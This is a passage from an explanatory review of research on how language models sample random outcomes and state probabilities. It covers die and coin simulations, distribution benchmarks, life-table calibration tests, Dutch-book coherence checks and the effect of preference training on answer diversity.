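Unlike GPT-4.1's figures, DeepSeek's figures for the die are hard to reconcile with its answers. The model answered 4 in all five replies to the plain request, yet the average probability of that answer was only 0.3. At that probability, five 4s in a row would happen about once in 400 attempts. Either the sample was very unusual, or the probabilities the interface returned did not describe how the model chose its answer.

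### Newer models

Kensho, the company where Lovering and colleagues did their research, later repeated the colour test on newer OpenAI models. It used 10,000 new examples for each model and switched reasoning off for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o still had the lowest average error of the models tested. GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the first colour listed, GPT-5.2 always chose the more common one, and GPT-5.1 sometimes favoured the less common one. Exact results varied between runs, even with a fixed random seed, but each model's overall pattern stayed much the same.

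GPT-5.2's rule correctly uses the numbers of marbles to decide which colour is more likely, and it is the best rule for guessing a marble's colour. But it simulates drawing marbles badly when the numbers are close. Changing the bag from 98 blue and 99 red marbles to 99 blue and 98 red should lower the probability of red by half a percentage point. Under GPT-5.2's rule, it would fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

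*The Randomness Floor* (2026) removes meaningful context from the prompt to examine how uneven a model's token probabilities are before any request for a random choice. This could help separate a general preference for certain tokens from a failure to use the numbers in a prompt, which a test with marbles alone cannot do.

The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 don't show whether reasoning would improve the spread. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the whole request many times and count how often each colour comes up.

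## Repeated draws from a named distribution

A researcher can test a model by asking it for many draws from a named distribution, such as flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and comparing their frequencies with the stated odds. The result depends heavily on whether the model writes all the draws in one reply or answers a fresh request for each.

### One long reply or many fresh requests

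Zhao and colleagues tested two sampling methods. In batch generation, the model writes 1,000 draws in a single reply. With independent requests, the researcher asks for a single draw in each of 1,000 separate requests, and the model never sees its earlier answers.

The results can differ because a model writing a list can take its earlier draws into account. Suppose a model simulating the 70/30 coin begins a list with eight heads. It can then make tails more likely, so the final share of heads may end up close to 70%. Flips of a real coin are independent, so a run of heads doesn't make tails more likely. When each draw is a separate request, the model has no earlier draws to balance, so the frequencies will be right only if its probabilities for a single answer are right.

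Gu and colleagues found signs of this in lists of 1,024 random digits. Some lists contained each digit about equally often but repeated the same pattern every ten values. The first numbers of many lists, taken together, did not follow the requested distribution. Lists of draws from a bell curve always opened with a number from a very narrow range. A model has no earlier draws to balance when it writes the first number, just as in a fresh request.

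When each new request included all the earlier draws, Gemini 2.5 Pro spread its digits fairly evenly but tended not to repeat recent ones. It mostly switched between 7 and the digits 1 and 2 when the request included only the latest draw.

### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 distributions. These included the 70/30 coin, the number of heads in ten fair flips, a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the standard normal distribution, but not a six-sided die.

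A model passed a test if its 1,000 draws did not differ significantly from the named distribution at the 1% level. A true random number generator would pass all 15 tests about 86% of the time. When models gave all their draws in one long reply, the best model, GPT-4o, passed six of the 15 tests (40%), and the median model passed one (7%). When each draw came from a fresh request, ten of the eleven models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the coin test.

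Pass rates don't show how far the draws were from the target, so Zhao and colleagues also report Wasserstein distances. For a coin with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, this distance is simply the gap between the share of heads and 0.7. A model that always answers heads therefore scores 0.30. The other distributions have similar reference points:

| Distribution | Best fixed answer | Distance for that answer | Median model, fresh requests | Range across models |
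|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, 70% heads | heads | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02–0.32 |
| Heads in ten fair flips | 5 | 1.23 | 1.2 | 0.80–5.0 |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.15–0.51 |
| Standard bell curve | 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.27–0.83 |

On the coin and the ten flips, the typical model did no better than a fixed answer. It did somewhat better on the even spread, where its score of 0.17 matches that of a model drawing evenly from only the middle third of the range. Five models scored 0.32 on the coin, slightly worse than the expected score for always answering heads. This is probably because Zhao and colleagues measured distances from a random reference sample instead of the exact odds. If 68% of that sample was heads, a model that always answered heads would score 0.32.

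Zhao and colleagues also conclude that models do steadily worse as distributions become more complex. The Wasserstein distances are weak evidence for this because they depend on the scale of the numbers. One of the complex distributions has a standard deviation about 11 times that of the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, so the same relative error produces a distance 11 times as large. Another, the Cauchy distribution, has such extreme outliers that its mean does not exist. Its true distance from any finite set of draws is infinite, and the published figures of about 3 to 8 depend on which outliers happened to be in the reference sample. Pass rates avoid both problems, but they don't fall steadily. With one long reply, GPT-4o passed all three of the simplest distributions, none of the four intermediate ones and three of the eight most complex.

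### Sample size and error

Zhao and colleagues report that the error grows as a model makes more draws, even with fresh requests. Their formula for fresh requests does not predict this, because it gives the error as a fixed mismatch plus noise that shrinks with more draws.

The expected distance never rises as draws are added, provided the draws are independent and the model's probabilities stay the same. Leaving out each of $N+1$ draws in turn gives $N+1$ smaller samples of $N$ draws. The full sample's distribution is the average of the smaller samples' distributions, and the Wasserstein distance from an average to a target is at most the average of the separate distances. The expected distance for $N+1$ draws is therefore no larger than for $N$.

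The reported increase in distance comes from only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, on two distributions, with between 50 and 2,000 draws. In a single run, the distance could rise by chance or because the provider changed something while the requests were running. More draws also make a statistical test more likely to reject a biased model, even if the bias stays the same.

When a model makes all its draws in one long reply, the error can grow because each draw depends on the ones before it. In these tests, the distance for long lists fell at first, then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 draws.

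### Exam questions with predictable answers

The same bias appears in ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions each, one per request, and told them to distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of its questions and at A in 4.5%, so a student who always chose C would get more than half of them right. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B in 46.8% of its questions and at D in 5.5%.

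The instruction is a little odd when a request produces only one question, because a single answer can't be evenly distributed. The model has to infer that it should choose the position at random. But models also failed when the prompt gave explicit probabilities. In another task, they wrote image-generator prompts describing a person in a coat, which was supposed to be one of seven colours with equal probability. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green.

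### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues investigated whether models fail because they don't understand the distribution they are asked for. They wrote out five simple distributions in prompts for GPT-4o and tried ten kinds of request. Eight were for a single draw, each sent 200 times per distribution. One was for a list of 20 examples, and one was for the probabilities, which ordinary software then used to make 200 draws. The table gives the total variation distance from the target for four of the requests and for always giving the most likely answer.

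| Target | Always the likeliest answer | Plain single draw | Single draw with silent steps | List of 20 | Written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 70/30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 40/10/0/10/40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 50/20/10/10/10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
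| Average | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Single draws were almost as far from the target as a fixed answer would be. The lists and written probabilities were close enough to the target that the remaining error could be noise, since 200 perfectly random draws would be about 0.04 from it on average.

GPT-4o used the odds in the prompt, but as if the request were for the most likely answer. When Jang and colleagues changed a 70/30 split between A and B to 30/70, it switched from answering A all 200 times to answering B all 200 times. When the prompt split the probability equally between 1 and 5, it always answered 1. These results rule out the idea that GPT-4o misread the request or lost track of the odds. Telling the model how skewed its earlier draws had been hardly helped, reducing the average distance only to 0.47.

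The 0.43 for step-by-step reasoning is weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning, because the prompt told GPT-4o to go through the steps silently and reply with only the result. Most of the improvement came from the fair coin.

Another version did have the model write out a procedure, and its average distance was 0.48. The model had to choose a number between 0 and 1 and use it to look up the answer. For the 70/30 split, a number below 0.7 means A and a higher one means B. Across 200 replies, GPT-4o did the lookup correctly, but the numbers it chose were not random. They were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

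The lists were not random either. GPT-4o wrote the 20 examples in almost the same order each time, and for the fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. The distance also depended heavily on the length of the list. For numbers from 1 to 5, it was 0.60 for a list of one, 0.24 for two and 0.00 for five, which suggests that nearly every list of five contained each number exactly once. Five random draws would do that only about 4% of the time. A list can therefore have the right proportions because the model wrote the values out in order rather than drawing them at random.

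Jang and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The distance was never above 0.05 for lists, but for single draws it averaged 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These two models differed even more clearly when asked to pick a random number from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers, and it gave 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from a fair generator.

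Since the prompts stated the probabilities, the model had to do little more than copy them to describe the distribution. A separate experiment with public-opinion surveys better tested what the model had learned. GPT-4o answered 100 survey questions in the role of 100 people with different backgrounds, and the pooled answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When it estimated the whole population's answers in one reply, the distance was 0.22. Estimating was more accurate even on the 25 questions where the estimates were worst (0.34 against 0.49).

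For 57 of 100 pairings of a simulated person and a question, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. This may not be a fault, because a real person would also tend to repeat an opinion. The pooled result is stronger evidence of a fault, because 100 different simulated people should have matched the survey's range of opinion much more closely than they did.

### Supplying the random number

GPT-4o's failure with the lookup procedure suggests a simple test in which the prompt supplies the random number. Gu and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. In one example, they gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the number 0.6394 and asked it to choose from seven colours. The model multiplied the number by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, took the colour at position 4, which was purple. For a bell curve, it treated the supplied number as a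 fraction and calculated the value with that fraction of the curve's area below it. Both are standard methods in software for turning evenly spread random numbers into draws from other distributions.

When supplied with numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the statistical test for choosing evenly from ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for producing a bell curve. The four models that passed the digit test all had a p-value of 0.23, so they probably converted the numbers identically. Without a supplied number, the p-value for Qwen3-32B's digits was below $10^{-234}$, so chance could not plausibly explain the unevenness.

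Models could also imitate a random number generator without running any code. Gu and colleagues put the generator's program and a seed in the prompt. Qwen3-8B worked out the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so 21.3% of the time. The method is slow because the model has to write out a long calculation for every draw. It also failed on a bell-curve generator that required multiplying very large numbers. It worked only with a supplied seed, because the seeds the models chose themselves were biased.

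In all these successes, the number or seed determined one right answer, which the model had to calculate. The models could not supply the randomness themselves. To use the sampling step, a model has to spread its probability across several possible answers, or across several starting numbers in its reasoning.

Gemini and Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering still failed every test of direct draws. In one case, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning described an internal random number generator that had produced a 3, but the model then answered 8. Turning reasoning off could make the results worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it had to choose a number from 1 to 100.

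### A benchmark with 448 problems

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, tested direct draws on a much wider range of problems. Their benchmark has 448 problems based on 40 distributions:

- 238 problems in words, some naming the distribution and others describing a situation, such as six components that each may fail with a given probability
- 160 short Python programs that use random numbers, for which the model has to give a possible output
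- 20 short lists to shuffle
- 30 practical situations with unpredictable results, such as which of two network messages arrives first

Each model answers every problem 100 times, each in a fresh request, normally with reasoning off. The researchers compare its answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value, the test compares the share of each sample at or below that value, and it rejects the model if the largest gap is too big. A model's score, called KS@100, is the percentage of problems on which the test does not reject it.

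Abaskohi and colleagues' test is lenient. It rejects a model only when the p-value is below 0.0001, which with these sample sizes requires a gap of about 0.22 between the model's answers and the target distribution. A model simulating a 70/30 coin could answer heads 90% of the time and pass, and one simulating an 85/15 coin could answer heads every time. Zhao and colleagues' version used more draws and a stricter threshold, so it rejected gaps above about 0.07. This helps explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 passed none of Zhao and colleagues' distributions with fresh requests but 22% of Abaskohi and colleagues' problems.

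Even so, no model passed more than a third of the problems, while an ordinary random number generator passed all of them:

| Model | After 10 draws | After 50 draws | After 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 88.6% | 51.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 42.5% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.3% | 37.6% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 86.6% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.7% | 34.7% | 17.7% |
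| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

Scores fall with more draws because the test can detect smaller errors. General ability did not predict success. Qwen3.5-2B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, beat both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that some large models do badly because they send each input through only a few specialised parts of the network, which might make their outputs less varied. But Nemotron 3 Super, which scored highest, also works this way. The results do not include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

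Letting models reason first gave only small gains on the word and code problems, about 1 percentage point for Nemotron 3 Super and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Asking for ten draws per reply helped much more, raising Nemotron 3 Super's score from about 35% to 52%, but asking for 35 draws per reply raised it only to 41%. As with other lists, these gains are less convincing because the test cannot detect whether the draws follow a predictable order.

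Some of the practical problems are unfair to the models. One describes a program that removes three unused objects from memory, named A, B and C, and ends with the question "What is one possible output?" Always answering "A" is correct, but the benchmark's target is for a third of the answers to be "A". Nemotron 3 Super passed 3% of the practical problems, while Llama 3.2 1B, one of the weakest models overall, passed 59%. The problems that name or directly describe the distribution better measure whether a model can draw from one on request. On those, Nemotron 3 Super passed 41%, GPT-4o 31%, GPT-5.4 14% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%.

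## Stated probabilities tested against known ones

Models that cannot sample from a distribution can often state its probabilities correctly, but the tests so far have been fairly easy. Either the prompt gave the odds or the answer was a familiar figure such as 1/6. Even so, many of the smaller models Mondal and colleagues tested got the dice questions wrong. In a harder test, the model has to work out a probability from what it has learned, and researchers can still look up the correct value.

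### Guessing an age at death

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test of this kind built from official death rates. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. The 808 questions vary the person's sex, the age already reached, and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

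LifeEval tests confidence calibration, since the model judges how likely its own answer is to be right. Unlike a trivia question, each item has a known correct confidence for each possible guess.

A life table gives, for each age $i$, the probability $q_i$ that someone who reaches that age dies within a year. A person now aged $a$ reaches age $i$ only by surviving every year in between, which has the probability

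$$S_i = (1-q_a)(1-q_{a+1})\cdots(1-q_{i-1}).$$

The chance of dying at age $i$ is then $S_i q_i$. If the model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, the true chance that it is right is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i = S_{k-r} - S_{k+r+1}.$$

The sum simplifies because $S_i q_i$ equals $S_i - S_{i+1}$, so everything between the two ends cancels. (If $k-r$ is below the person's current age, the sum starts at the current age.)

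The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* makes this easy to calculate, because it also lists how many of 100,000 newborns survive to each age. In the 2023 table, 98,033 men reach 25, 66,722 reach 73 and 38,760 reach 84. A guess of 78 is within 5 years if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83, so its chance is (66,722 − 38,760)/98,033, or 28.5%. LifeEval used the table for 2022. For the same 25-year-old man, the 2023 table gives:

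| Margin | True chance for a guess of 78 | Best guess | True chance for the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.8% | 87 | 10.2% |
| 5 years | 28.5% | 86 | 35.5% |
| 10 years | 53.8% | 84 | 59.7% |
| 20 years | 86.4% | 77 | 86.5% |

His life expectancy is about 77, but for narrow margins the best guess is close to 87, the most common age at death.

The table's probabilities are true only by convention. They apply one year's death rates to the rest of a person's life, so an estimate for a young man could reasonably differ somewhat if it allowed for improvements in medicine. This could explain an error of a few percentage points, but not the largest errors on the test.

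### Similar guesses, different confidence

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. They scored each guess by its true chance of being right, which removes the luck of individual outcomes, and then calculated expected calibration error (ECE) in the usual way. These are the averages for the two groups and for five of the models:

| Model | Stated confidence | True chance | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
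|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| OpenAI o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, and ten of the eleven models averaged between 53% and 55%. The models were therefore about equally good at guessing ages and differed mainly in how well they judged their guesses. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

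Some models may have recalled the life table. Michael and colleagues had another model read the reasoning in each answer, and it found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and in half of o3's. But recall can't explain all of the reasoning models' success, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed clear signs of it in only one answer and still had an ECE of 0.040.

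The division into reasoning and chat models is also doubtful. On logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, got 97% right, while the two Claude models classed as reasoning models got 42% and 45%. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have reasoned at length while the Claude models did not. The chat group also contains the smallest and oldest models, so the gap between 0.037 and 0.150 can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

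*Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, an earlier paper from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also found that calibration depends on how a model is asked for a probability. It tested 17 models on predicting people's circumstances from survey data, a task in which nobody could predict every individual correctly. Probabilities taken from multiple-choice answers were widely miscalibrated, with base models too unsure and instruction-tuned models too sure. Asking for a probability in words gave substantially better calibration.

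### The hard-easy effect

Averaging LifeEval's results across margins partly cancels large errors in opposite directions. With a margin of 1 year, the eleven models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If the test had contained only these two margins, with equal numbers of questions at each, average confidence would have been 57.4% and average accuracy 50.8%. That difference of 6.6 points is smaller than the error at either margin.

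The models lowered their confidence for harder questions, but not by enough. Between the two margins, the true chance fell by 82 points, while stated confidence fell by only 46.

The hard-easy slope in the table measures this for each model. Michael and colleagues defined a question's difficulty as one minus the best achievable chance, and the slope is the rate at which overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence falls in step with the true chance, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 1.00, was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest. The slope of 0.19 for o3 implies that its overconfidence was about 15 points higher when the best achievable chance was 10% than when it was 90%, even though its average confidence and the average true chance differed by only about 0.1 points.

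ECE can also miss such errors because they partly cancel when an easy question and a hard one receive the same stated confidence. With LifeEval, researchers could avoid this by averaging the absolute gap between stated and true probability on each question, a calculation that ordinary benchmarks don't allow.

The simplest explanation for the hard-easy effect is regression to the mean. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) examines how error in people's judgements can produce both faults at once. A hypothetical test has equal numbers of questions whose true chances are 10%, 50% and 90%. A forecaster states the right figure half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. The average stated probability is then 30% on the 10% questions (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50) and 70% on the 90% questions. The forecaster has no wish to appear confident, and overall confidence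 matches overall accuracy at 50%, but the stated probabilities average 20 points too high on the hard questions and 20 points too low on the easy ones.

The same forecasts look different when a researcher sorts them by the probability the forecaster stated. Events given a 90% probability happen only 70% of the time, so the forecaster seems overconfident when sure of an answer. It is also correct to describe the same person as underconfident on easy questions.

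Sorting questions by their results can make even a calibrated forecaster look overconfident on the hard ones, as happens when a benchmark keeps only questions that models got wrong. The same effect may distort comparisons between ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4o got 36% of the law-school puzzles right with an average confidence of 86%, and 93% of a set of SAT reading questions right with a confidence of 79%, but perhaps it had no way to tell which test was harder. On LifeEval it could tell, because the prompt included the margin, and it is clear even without a life table that a guess is less likely to be within 1 year than within 20.

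Random error also doesn't fully explain the weakest models' results. It pulls stated probabilities towards the middle of the range, so it can't explain why Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 80% on a test where the true chance averaged 53%.

### Probability puzzles

LifeEval requires a model to combine remembered facts with a calculation, and a mistake in either can make the answer wrong. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested calculation separately in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* They gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems in which the intuitive answer is wrong. Each model answered every problem four times with reasoning and four times without. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive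 problems, at 84%.

Avena and colleagues also disguised some famous puzzles by changing their stories. The models had solved nearly all the originals, apart from Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by more than 20% on the disguised versions. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three.

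In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart, and opens at random one of the unchosen doors with a sheep behind it. It turns out to be the ordinary one. There are three possible first choices, each with a chance of 1/3:

- If the contestant chose the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one.
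- If the contestant chose the car, the host would reveal the ordinary sheep half the time.
- If the contestant chose the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it.

The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3},$$

so the contestant should stay. Several models gave the famous answer, "switch".

This mistake is good evidence that models sometimes rely on a remembered solution. The 20% fall is weaker evidence, because a disguised puzzle may also be harder to follow, and some models recognised the original anyway. The 59% comes from only 20 counterintuitive problems chosen to mislead, so it doesn't estimate how often models miscalculate probabilities in ordinary use. The models tested also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.

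A model's accuracy on these puzzles does not measure its calibration. Each puzzle has one correct answer, and a model that writes 0.66 when the answer is 0.67 can lose as much credit as one that writes 0.1. The number is a probability about the puzzle, like "1/6" for a die, not the model's confidence in its answer. To test confidence calibration, Avena and colleagues would also have had to ask the models how likely each solution was to be correct.

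### Stating a whole distribution

Many practical questions ask for a quantity, such as an average salary, and a single probability doesn't describe the uncertainty well. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas (2026) had models state a whole distribution instead. They calculated 178 statistics from Glassdoor job listings, PitchBook data on company finances, and the US health survey NHANES. To make the answers hard to look up, they narrowed most of the statistics with up to three randomly chosen conditions, as in the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The model chose a type of distribution, such as a bell curve, and gave its centre and width. The width was supposed to show the model's uncertainty about the average, not how much individual people differ.

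Renda and colleagues compared each model with a simple statistical method that uses five random records, such as the weights of five people from the relevant population. They divided the model's average error by the method's, so a ratio of 1 means the model's knowledge is worth about five data points. Suppose weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg. The average of five people would typically miss the true average by about $0.8 \times 20/\sqrt{5}$, or 7 kg. A model worth five data points would miss by the same amount, and a model worth 20 data points would miss by half as much.

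By this measure, most of the models did no better than an estimate based on five records. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of those about jobs. It was more accurate than the 30-record estimate on 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. The financial figure didn't change, probably because a few enormous companies dominate the averages and even 30 records are a poor guide. An estimate based on five records can therefore be fairly good in one field and nearly useless in another.

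The comparison also puts the models at a slight disadvantage. The five records come from the same dataset as the correct answer, so they share any peculiarities in how the data was collected, while a model has to rely on general knowledge. Even so, adding the model's estimate to the five records gave a better result than the records alone about 70% of the time in each dataset.

Renda and colleagues judged the distributions themselves by the continuous ranked probability score. This is the Brier score of the model's probability that the answer is at most $x$, added up over all possible values of $x$. Lower scores are better. The score for o4-mini was about the same as the five-record method's on finance, 17% higher on health and more than twice as high on jobs.

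The correct value should fall in each quarter of a calibrated model's distributions 25% of the time. For every model, it fell in the lowest quarter too often, which means the models tended to overestimate. On the financial questions, it also fell in the highest quarter too often, so the distributions were too narrow. For the best models, the range that included 80% of the correct values on these questions extended three standard deviations from the centre, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated bell curve. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

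### Tests that need no answer

Life tables and survey data cover only a small share of the questions people ask. But even when nobody knows the right probability, a model's probabilities should be coherent, meaning consistent with one another. If it gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, it should give a 30% chance of no rain.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning turned off, whether a label such as "contradiction" applied to a text, and separately whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Across 480 pairs of questions, the sum of the stated probabilities was off by an average of 0.122. The sum of the token probabilities was off by an average of 0.293, in the opposite direction. The token probabilities favoured "no" to both questions in 196 pairs, while the stated probabilities more often favoured "yes" to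 both.

They also tested Jev, a commercial model trained specifically to return probabilities. It did better on these pairs, with an average miss of 0.064. But when it separately judged three labels, exactly one of which could apply, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues note that in another study GPT-5 was almost perfectly coherent on pairs of opposites, so not every model has this fault.

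*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) checks many related probabilities at once. It treats each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a share's return the next day would be slightly negative, 0.3833 that it would be slightly positive, and 0.8167 that it would be one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. If bets were priced at these probabilities, someone could buy a third of a unit of each of the first two and sell a third of a unit of the combined one. The payouts would always cancel, leaving a guaranteed profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011.

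Andrews and Sarkar use the largest guaranteed profit, with total stakes limited to 1, as their measure of incoherence. It equals

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\big|\pi(E_i) - p_i\big|,$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $E_i$ and $\pi$ ranges over all coherent sets of probabilities. In other words, it is the smallest change that would repair the forecasts, judged by the probability that has to move furthest. In the example, raising the two low figures by 0.011 and lowering the high one by 0.011 is enough.

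Fifteen models received the past 60 days' returns for a share and answered questions about 14 related events, each in a separate request. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216, partly because daily returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who quoted its probabilities would score about 0.205, which leaves little room to do much better. The models differed far more clearly in coherence than in accuracy, although the two rankings were similar.

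Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. One of the most damaging was a note in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of about 70%. The same note accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events, which can't both have a 70% chance. Even a mention of having had coffee that morning had a measurable effect. Since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, the incoherence didn't come from randomness. It almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions in one request.

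A guaranteed profit also limits how accurate a model can be. The true probabilities must be coherent, so at least one of the model's figures must be wrong by at least the amount of the profit. For Mistral Small 3.2, at least one figure in a typical set of 14 must be wrong by at least about 20 percentage points. A profit of zero doesn't show that the figures are accurate. A model that gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3 on every question is coherent, even when the right label is obvious.

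## Where the failures come from and what training changes

When a model answers 4 to almost every request for a die roll, patterns in the training text may explain why it favours 4. The training that turns a base model into an assistant seems to be the main reason it almost never gives another face.

### Favourite numbers

People who try to choose a number at random pick 7 too often, and West and Potts found the same bias in Llama 3.1. They asked several versions of the model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, one per request, until each version had given 1,500 valid answers. The most common answer was 7 even in the base versions, which otherwise spread their answers fairly evenly. Meta's instruction-tuned version gave 7 most of the time.

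Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour 7 and 42 because these numbers are common in the training text. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and it can't explain every preference. When they asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to choose "up". When they reordered the list as "up, down, left, right, fire", models tended to choose "left" and "right". The favourites were near the middle of the list both times.

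Having a favourite number also doesn't explain why a model almost never gives the others. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, and 78% of its answers were 42. When they told it not to pick 42, 52% of its answers were 37.

### Base models and their tuned versions

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training can damage calibration. In its reliability diagrams for multiple-choice questions, the base model was close to the diagonal and the final model was much further from it.

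*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared the stages of that training in an open 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. One version had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good replies. Another also had direct preference optimization, in which a model learns to favour the better of two replies. The preference-trained version's confidence was significantly worse calibrated than that of the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to preference training not using a proper score, whereas the first two stages of training minimise the log score, which is proper.

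A short calculation shows how preferences can concentrate a model's answers. Preference training typically aims for a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives answer $a$ the probability $\pi_0(a)$, the reward is $r(a)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best probabilities are

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

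If all six faces of a die earn the same reward, training doesn't change their proportions. But if one face earns 0.3 more than the others and $\beta$ is 0.1, its odds against each of the others rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and its probability goes from 1/6 to 80%. A slightly higher reward for one valid answer can therefore make the others rare.

Random draws become less accurate before preference training begins. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a copy from every training stage, on five simple distributions. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The proper score used in supervised fine-tuning rewards matching the example replies rather than a fair die. If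 few of the examples involve random choices, or if the number chosen is usually 7, a model can fit the examples well and still draw badly.

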